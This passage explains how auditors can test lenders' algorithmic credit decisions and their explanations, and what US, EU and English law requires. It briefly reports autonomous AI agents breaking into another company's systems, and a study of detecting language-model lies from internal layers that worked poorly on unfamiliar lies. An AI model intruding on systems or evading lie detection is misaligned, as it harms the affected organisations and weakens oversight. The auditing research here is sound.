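Anchors help less reliably. An anchor for a linear model can be entirely accurate and still cover only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out from the first decision. In the worst case, the auditor therefore needs about as many queries as without explanations. But in an experiment on census data, ordinary anchors reduced the number of queries needed to estimate the model's weights by more than half.

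For a decision tree, the auditor checks whether the feature appears on the path of tests that explains the decision. If it doesn't, the auditor changes a value to reach another branch. Yadav and colleagues tried this on trees that did use the feature. In a tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit card records, the auditor found a test on the customer's sex after 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random pairs. To certify that a tree never uses sex, however, the auditor has to see every branch, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

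All these results assume a truthful provider. If the provider answers every query using a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor can't detect it. If the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than they save. Ignoring constant factors, measuring an anchor's precision to within 1% takes about 10,000 queries, while testing random pairs to detect a feature that matters in 1% of them takes about 100. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

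### Where one explanation holds

LIME and SHAP scores don't show which other cases they cover. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out that requires only the ability to query the model. The method looks for the largest box around a case within which the explanation keeps a required fidelity, meaning its predictions stay close enough to the model's output. In a box of half-width w, every feature may differ from the original case by up to w.

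The method samples points from a box and checks the explanation at each. If the explanation is good enough at all of them, the method tries a larger box. If it fails at one, the method tries a smaller box. Suppose the explanation fails badly in a share s of the box. The chance that Q random queries all miss those places is at most

e^(−Q × s)

The chance that 1,000 queries all miss the failures is about 0.00005 if the explanation fails in 1% of the box, but 0.99 if it fails in 0.001%. The certificate is therefore unreliable when the exceptions are confined to small regions, and the auditor doesn't know how small those regions are. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the size of these regions from the sampled fidelities. They also offer a method that concentrates queries where the explanation has already done poorly, which helps most when there are ten thousand features or more.

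On credit data from FICO, SHAP explanations usually matched the model exactly for the applicant they explained, while LIME explanations were often less exact there but stayed accurate over a wider range of feature changes. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the required 0.75 even at the applicant's original features, so the method certified no region for LIME, though it certified a small one for SHAP.

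A certified region also lets the provider reuse an explanation. To cover the FICO applicants, the researchers needed LIME explanations for only about a tenth of them, which cut queries by roughly 80%. But they used a looser test than the certificate requires, counting an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of the features fell inside the box. The reused explanations still mostly kept the required fidelity. An auditor could ask for Anna's box and check whether Daniel is inside it, so the lender could no longer decide afterwards which comparisons count.

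### Facts that settle a decision

A sufficient set is a group of features whose values for an applicant settle the decision, whatever values the other features take. Anna's income is sufficient in the lender's small tree but not in the network, which approved Daniel, who has the same income.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Gur and Eliav, 2025) distinguishes three strengths of this guarantee. A baseline guarantee holds when fixed stand-in values replace the other features. A probabilistic guarantee holds for most values drawn from some distribution, as with an anchor. A robust guarantee holds for every value within a stated distance of the original.

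Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, tested rules for the Adult census data against all possible combinations of the remaining features. About 87% of the rules from Anchors had exceptions, as did 97.4% of the rules from a method that checks only the people in the dataset. Some of these exceptions may be people who could never exist, but a certificate that allows no exceptions has to rule them out too.

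Geng and colleagues also prove that every counterfactual must change at least one feature in every sufficient set. Suppose the lender tells Anna that her income and short time in the job were enough for refusal, whatever else was true, and also that she would have been approved with less debt. An auditor can tell that at least one of these statements is false without querying the network.

Proving something about every possible applicant generally requires access to the model itself, because there are too many applicants to test with queries. Even with that access, finding a proof can be slow, and guarantees for the whole model can be harder to obtain than guarantees for one case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows this for linear models with yes-or-no features. A program can check whether some of an applicant's features guarantee approval by setting every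 other feature to its least favorable value and computing the score once. It is harder to check whether knowing a given set of features is enough to predict the decision for every applicant.

Suppose a scorecard gives 57, 41, 35, 22 and 14 points for five facts and 1 point for having a landline, and approves anyone who scores at least 100. The landline can matter only if some combination of the other five adds up to exactly 99. None does, so the landline never affects a decision. The number of combinations grows from 32 with five facts to more than a billion billion with 60. A computer can still handle a scorecard with small whole-number points by listing the totals that can be reached, but the problem becomes difficult when the points have many digits.

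In the single-query audit, features can take any numerical value, so every nonzero weight changes some decision. If the features are yes-or-no, a feature with a nonzero weight may never change a decision, though a zero weight still shows that a feature never matters.

For other models, finding the smallest sufficient set can be easier for the whole model than for a single case. The table shows how hard each task is. "Fast" means the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

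| Model | For one decision | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | No fast method known |
| Decision tree | No fast method known | Fast |
| Neural network | Hard even with a tool that can check any proposed set | Manageable with such a tool |

One decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, and a program has to find the smallest among them. The whole model has exactly one minimal sufficient set, made up of every feature that affects the decision for at least one applicant. To find this set for a neural network, a program can test the features one by one, using a verification tool to check whether any two inputs that differ only in that feature get different outputs. Each check can take a very long time for a large network.

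For linear models and trees, the hardness results assume that P ≠ NP, or that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The comparison for neural networks also assumes that certain harder classes of problems are distinct, which is widely accepted too. The results rule out a fast method that works for every model, but they don't show that the time needed must grow exponentially. None of them relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long such problems take to solve.

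Bassan, Gur and Eliav prove that, for neural networks, even roughly approximating the smallest sufficient set is hard in the worst case. Their alternative is to train the network to output a sufficient set with each decision. During training, the program replaces the features outside that set, runs the case again and penalizes the network if the decision changes. It also penalizes large sets. This produces short reasons quickly, but the researchers measure how often the reasons are sufficient on test cases, which is useful evidence about the network but doesn't prove that the next applicant's reason will be sufficient.

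### Binding the provider to its model

An honest certificate can become worthless if the provider later changes the model. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much a provider could change the gap between two groups' approval rates while still giving the same answer for every case the auditor checked.

Suppose 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of 500. The lender approves 300 from the first group and 250 from the second, so the gap is 10 percentage points. It could widen the gap by approving any of the 200 people it refused in the first group, or by refusing any of the 250 it approved in the second. That makes 450 possible changes. If the auditor checks B cases, the lender can still increase the gap by at least

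(450 − B) / 500

With 100 cases checked, that is 70 points, and the gap could reach 80 however the auditor chooses the cases. The calculation assumes the lender can use any model, and the gap widened less in experiments with real types of model. But checking more cases reduced the room for manipulation without eliminating it, so a certificate also needs some way to hold the lender to the model it submitted.

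In *ExpProof*, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string computed from its model's weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later produce different weights that match it. With each decision, the customer receives a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without disclosing the private data behind it. The customer can use the proof to verify that the committed model produced both the decision and the explanation, and that the provider followed the agreed version of LIME.

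LIME's result depends on randomly altered copies of the case, so a dishonest provider could try many samples and keep the one that suits it best. *ExpProof* prevents this by combining a secret random number that the provider committed to in advance with one that the customer sends along with the application, so that neither side can control the sample. To save time, the proof checks that the linear model is the best fit instead of repeating LIME's search for it. In tests on small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes in size.

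Anna would therefore know that the lender hadn't swapped models or tampered with her explanation, but not whether the committed model was fair or whether LIME described it well. The lender also chose the settings before committing to them.

### Several valid explanations for one decision

*ExpProof* fixes the method of explanation because different methods can give different answers. A provider that may choose among them can pick the one that suits it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) shows four explanations of one prediction that a patient has diabetes. One ranks a measure of family history first, and another ranks blood glucose first. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index against the prediction, while LIME counts it in favor.

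*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a provider's specification, which consists of its models, its methods for generating explanations and a criterion for ranking them, including a rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if the specified models and methods can produce another one that ranks higher.

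In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman, and its model would approve five altered versions of her application. These are two of them:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| Version A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| Version B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

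If the lender's criterion is to change as few features as possible, version A ranks first. Showing her version B, which doesn't reveal that gender affected the decision, would then be cherry-picking. But the lender could look at the results and then announce that it ranks explanations by distance, a common and reasonable criterion that puts version B first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

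The definition takes the specification as given, so it misses one way to hide the same fact. A lender could reasonably announce in advance that it never suggests a change of gender, because applicants can't act on such advice. Its letters would then conceal the role of gender without any cherry-picking. An auditor needs a separate test to detect that role, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in gender.

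### How far an auditor can detect the choice

If a provider discloses its models, code, ranking criterion and random seeds (the numbers that determine the random steps), an auditor can rerun everything and check whether a better explanation was available. Hinns and colleagues did this for a model trained on the Adult data and a counterfactual method run with ten different seeds. The provider claimed to choose the nearest counterfactual but secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The rerun exposed this because some of its explanations were farther away than necessary. When the provider instead claimed to change the fewest features, none of the first ten cases exposed the deception, but eight of the first 100 did.

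With this access, the auditor can confirm that the disclosed procedure produces the reported explanation, but can't rule out that the provider tried many other procedures first.

An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the seeds, or might not have the model. Such an auditor can't count on cherry-picked explanations looking worse on average, because often they don't. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, where one run could change any feature and the other had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average. The method stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so luck affects the result, and a narrower search can even improve it. Changing the seed often made more difference than the restriction did.

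Detection is almost hopeless if customers have only their letters, because any explanation could be the best one under some model, method and criterion. The main exception is when a provider claims to use a simple model, such as a linear one without a combined term for income and gender. In that model, a higher income can't help women and hurt men, so if the letters imply that it does, the claim must be false. Customers still wouldn't know what the provider actually did.

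An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better alternative, but can rule it out only by checking every alternative the procedure could produce. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. An industry could agree on a method, a ranking criterion and a set of seeds. It could also state computing limits in steps rather than time, because the time a computation takes depends on the hardware. Drawing the random numbers jointly, as in *ExpProof*, similarly limits the provider's choices.

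Fairwashing means using explanations to make a system look fairer than it is, for example by selecting favorable explanations or presenting a simplified model that leaves out the discriminatory part. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations worked out afterwards from queries alone can never certify that a model reasons fairly. A model might approve loans for two applicants but weigh debt more heavily for one because of ethnicity, and the decisions wouldn't reveal it. Their claim is about the model's reasoning, and an auditor who can change the ethnicity on an application can still test whether it affects the decision.

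Some fairwashing can be detected. Rawal and colleagues take the features an explanation ranks highest, find the real cases most similar on those features, and check whether the decisions in those cases predict the one being explained. They report that this test detected one known kind of manipulation every time. The test works because it uses only real cases, while that manipulation relies on how the model treats artificial ones. But an explanation that names a harmless stand-in for the real cause could still pass, like the letter that gave a housing estate as the reason.

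### What fuller access adds

Outside investigators often get much less than these checks require. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Companies say that wider access could expose trade secrets and private data.

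To measure what wider access would add, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, varying how much of the audited model each could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the networks estimated the gap between two groups' approval rates, access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and more outputs give a better estimate.

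Access mattered most when the developer might be lying. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the decisions could do no better than guess, even with unlimited queries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, seeing the model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, and seeing the layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. The models tested were small and had five features.

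The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer improved detection more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Auditors with 100 transcripts and that layer scored 0.92, while those with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts and the layer scored 0.98. Access to further layers helped little for most of the models.

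Much of this advantage disappeared on new kinds of lies. With all layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on others, and for one kind it was close to chance. More training data sometimes made the result worse, probably because the auditor learned details peculiar to the original lies. A lender could therefore give an auditor full access to its language model and still get a misleading certificate if the auditor had learned to recognize lies only from models instructed to lie.

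## What does the law demand of reasons given case by case?

Few lenders would voluntarily open their models to an auditor, so what the auditor sees depends largely on what the law makes them disclose. The law could require a reason for refusing Anna, the rule behind all the lender's decisions, or consistent treatment of similar applicants. US credit law mostly requires the reason for the refusal. European data protection law also requires some account of the decision procedure. Courts in the United States and England expect public agencies to explain why they treat similar cases differently.

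### Anna's letter under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. The statement must give the principal reasons, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards.

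The official comments on this rule, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, add that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the reason in Anna's letter could be the single word "income".

That letter would be accurate, but it wouldn't give an auditor a condition to test on other applicants. Without the $25,000 threshold, the auditor can't tell whether Anna's reason also applies to Daniel, and so can't calculate its sufficiency. A lender could also cite "number of existing loans" both to an applicant who had too many and to one who had none and therefore no repayment record.

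Daniel wouldn't get a letter, because a lender can notify an applicant of approval by paying out the loan. Nobody has to record that his eleven years with one employer made up for his income. An auditor who collects only the letters that Regulation B requires will therefore have only refusals, among which consistency is 1 whatever the lender does. The test for conflicting precedents fails too, since it compares the reasons for refusals with the reasons for approvals.

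Some refusals don't produce a written reason either. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give its reasons orally. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days.

### Which reasons count as principal

The comments don't prescribe one method for choosing the principal reasons. For a scoring system, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose Anna has 40 points and needs 60:

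| Factor | Anna's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 18 |
| Years in the job | 8 | 18 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Credit history | 20 | 22 | 2 | 26 | 6 |

The first method identifies years in the job as her main reason, and the second identifies income. Both are acceptable, so a lender could try both methods and report whichever reason it preferred without breaking this rule. It could also give both reasons, since the regulation sets no maximum, although the comments suggest that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

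The lender's network doesn't award separate points for each factor. SHAP would supply something like them, since it measures each feature's effect against the average prediction, much as the second method does. The comments also allow any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two they describe. But it is hard to show that SHAP's results are similar when neither method can be applied to the network.

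If a lender replaced the network with a language model that reads a file and writes out a decision, the system could well count as "judgmental" under Regulation B, which applies that term to any system that isn't statistically derived and validated. The lender's reasons would then have to relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". But no person makes the decision, and the model's chain of thought may not reliably show which facts it used.

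### The withdrawn guidance

The CFPB twice explained how these duties apply to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms make it hard to identify the reasons for a refusal. It concluded that lenders may not use such algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defense. A footnote added that explanations generated afterwards, such as those from LIME and SHAP, only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. The CFPB warned that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

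The circular also quoted court decisions on why the duty exists. Explanations let applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit, and lenders who know they must explain themselves will be less inclined to discriminate. When a lender uses a network, the duty can discourage discrimination only by influencing the people who build the network, for the reason Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give.

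The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) discusses the checklist on the bureau's sample letter, which includes reasons such as ["Insufficient number of credit references provided"](https://www.consumerfinance.gov).

A lender may not choose the closest reason on a checklist if its real reason is something else. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't an adequate reason, even if the lender believes the profession indicates future income.

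The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, pending a review.

The duty hasn't changed, because the circulars only interpreted it. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, and the official comments still require accuracy. Lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's stated view that an algorithm can't be used if nobody can explain its refusals, along with the warning about validating approximations. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation.

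### Like treatment, for some groups

ECOA requires like treatment only with respect to the characteristics it protects. If the lender refuses Anna and approves someone with an identical record for no good reason, the lender doesn't violate the ban on discrimination unless a protected characteristic was involved.

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", also called disparate impact. It covered policies that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another. A regulator could use those two figures to ask the lender to justify the policy behind them, without knowing the reason for any single refusal.

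The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test. The bureau argues that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. It also worries that lenders might consider race to avoid liability. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Many also argue that the test matters more as artificial intelligence spreads through lending.

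Under the new rule, neutral criteria can still violate the act if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis. According to a law firm's summary, Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

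Case-by-case explanations are poor evidence of intention. They may show that a postcode lowered a person's score, but not why the designers included postcodes as an input. A regulator would have to look for that reason in design documents and internal messages.

The change may not last. Two organizations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

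Disparate-impact claims are also still possible under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that they remain available under state laws. New Jersey has its own new rule, and Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the industry has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices. A lender could therefore have to justify its approval rates in one state but not in another.

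### Colorado and California

Some states have written separate rules for automated decisions. Colorado's 2024 artificial intelligence act combined all three demands to some degree. As passed, it required a company that used a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan to state the principal reasons, how far the system contributed, what data it used, and where the data came from. The company also had to assess the system's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including discriminatory effects. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, to allow time for amendments, so a lender shouldn't assume the 2024 wording is current law.

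California's privacy regulations give people a right to learn the logic of an automated system that makes a significant decision about them, and how the business used the system's output. Businesses already using such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply. A lending decision counts as significant, but the state's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law. That exemption would cover most of the data in Anna's application for a personal loan. The regulations are more likely to help her if she applies for a loan for her business.

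### The procedure actually applied

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires them, and usually gives the person affected a right to human review and to contest the result. Article 15 gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed over whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

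The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question on February 27, 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check. An Austrian court had already found that the credit agency failed to explain the logic of the check, and the remaining dispute was over what the agency had to provide.

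The Court held that a person may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

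If Anna lived in Vienna and the lender used its small decision tree, the lender could satisfy the Court by giving her the whole rule in a sentence. If it used the network, it could explain which data it used and tell her that she would have been approved if her income were €5,000 higher. An auditor can check this statement, called a counterfactual explanation, with a single query. The statement holds for Anna's file as it stands, but another applicant with the same income might need €10,000 more, or nothing more. The lender could tell each of them the truth without explaining why the amounts differ.

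To find out whether the lender treats her like Daniel, Anna would need information about him. The Court ruled that a national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person asking may see. This procedure could put Daniel's file in front of a judge, but it starts with one person's request and isn't a review of all the lender's decisions.

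### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 22 of the GDPR mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the new right would matter most to applicants refused by a loan officer who relied on the network's score.

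The date Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. The act generally applies from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the category that includes credit scoring. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. A lender could argue that the article defining high-risk systems is among the postponed provisions, so no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Both readings are plausible, so Anna would be safer relying on the GDPR for now.

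The postponed sections also contain the duties that would most help a regulator understand the whole system. They require providers to document a system's general logic, examine its training data for bias and ensure that the system keeps logs. On the literal reading, applicants can already ask for explanations of single decisions, more than a year before the lender has to produce the documents that would put those explanations in context.

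### When a public agency decides

If a federal loan agency ran the network instead of a private lender, the Administrative Procedure Act would generally require it to give a brief statement of its grounds when it denied a written application. Courts would also expect the agency to explain inconsistent decisions, which no rule on refusal letters requires of a private lender.

The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then changed its policy and found two awards broadcasts indecent. The Supreme Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself in more detail if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have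 seriously relied on the old policy.

The Labor Department failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades it had treated service advisors at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and the industry had built its pay arrangements around the exemption. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation. The Supreme Court held that courts could not defer to the new regulation.

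Some commenters raised the same objection to the CFPB's removal of the effects test, arguing that the bureau hadn't properly explained such a large change after fifty years. The bureau replied that its detailed discussion was explanation enough and concluded that reliance on the old reading didn't outweigh the need to follow the statute's text.

A network makes it hard for an agency to meet the standard in *Fox*. If the agency retrains the network and the new version gives more weight to income, the agency will refuse some people this month whom it would have approved last month. Every letter may be accurate, yet the agency can't explain a change that nobody at the agency has noticed. To find the change, it would have to run the old and new versions on the same applications and look for decisions that differ.

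English law comes closer to requiring decision-makers to compare individual cases. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but planning inspectors, who hear appeals over building permission, must give them. In *North Wiltshire District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector may depart from an earlier decision in a similar case, but should consider the importance of consistency and explain the departure. Lord Justice Mann proposed a practical test, which is whether deciding the new case in a certain way would necessarily mean disagreeing with some critical aspect of the earlier decision.

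The test would treat two loan letters differently even if both cited Anna's low income. If the agency wrote that nobody could repay a loan on $22,000, it would contradict a critical part of Daniel's approval and have to explain why. It would not face that problem if it wrote that Anna had no long employment record to offset her income. The reason has to account for the earlier case as well as her own, somewhat as in Horty's reason model. But someone has to notice Daniel's file among thousands before the test can be applied.

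English courts have not recognised a general right to equal treatment. In *R (Gallaher Group) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), a regulator had mistakenly promised one company that it would benefit if other companies won their appeals against fines, and later paid that company back. Others that had settled on similar terms asked for the same. The Supreme Court refused, holding that unequal treatment is not a separate ground for overturning a decision and that the regulator didn't have to repeat its mistake. By the same logic, an agency could tell Anna that Daniel's loan was an error. That answer becomes less convincing each time the network makes the same error, so an auditor would want to know how often it has.

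### True letters and unequal treatment

A lender can give every refused applicant a true reason and still treat similar applicants differently. Suppose Lena and Martin apply to the private lender with identical finances but live in different neighborhoods. The network starts from an average of 85 points, approves anyone with at least 50, and adjusts their scores as follows:

| | Lena | Martin |
|---|---|---|
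| Income | −20 | −20 |
| Credit history | −6 | −6 |
| Debt | −4 | −4 |
| Years in the job | −3 | −3 |
| Forty inputs related to the neighborhood | −0.5 each, −20 in total | 0 |
| Final score | 32 | 52 |

The lender refuses Lena and cites the four factors that lowered her score the most: income, credit history, debt and years in the job. Her neighborhood lowered her score as much as her income did, but that effect is spread across forty inputs, none of which comes near the top four. Regulation B doesn't clearly settle whether the lender should treat those inputs as one factor, and a lender could even defend listing them separately as more specific.

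A European-style explanation can be just as accurate and just as incomplete. If Lena's income were high enough to avoid the 20-point deduction, she would score 52, so the lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have led to approval. Moving to Martin's neighborhood would also have led to approval, but the lender might leave that out as impractical.

Martin gets his loan and does not receive a letter. A regulator who reads every letter the lender has sent will find no mention of neighborhoods. If the neighborhoods differ in ethnic makeup, the CFPB could have started from the groups' approval rates under the old effects test. Under its new rule, the bureau would need evidence that someone intended the forty inputs to work as a proxy.

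Even to compare approval rates, the regulator needs data that the letters don't contain, including the files of approved applicants and some way to tell who belongs to which group. For most consumer loans other than mortgages, Regulation B bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, so analysts usually estimate it from names and addresses. Some commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use such estimates to check their own compliance.

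The regulator could also test the lender by submitting Lena's application twice, once with her address and once with Martin's. The CFPB published a pilot study of matched-pair testing in small-business lending in 2024 and cautioned against generalizing its findings to the wider market. Automated lending would make such tests much cheaper, since a regulator could run thousands of pairs through the network. However, a duty to give reasons doesn't oblige the lender to accept test applications, so the regulator would have to rely on its separate powers to examine lenders.
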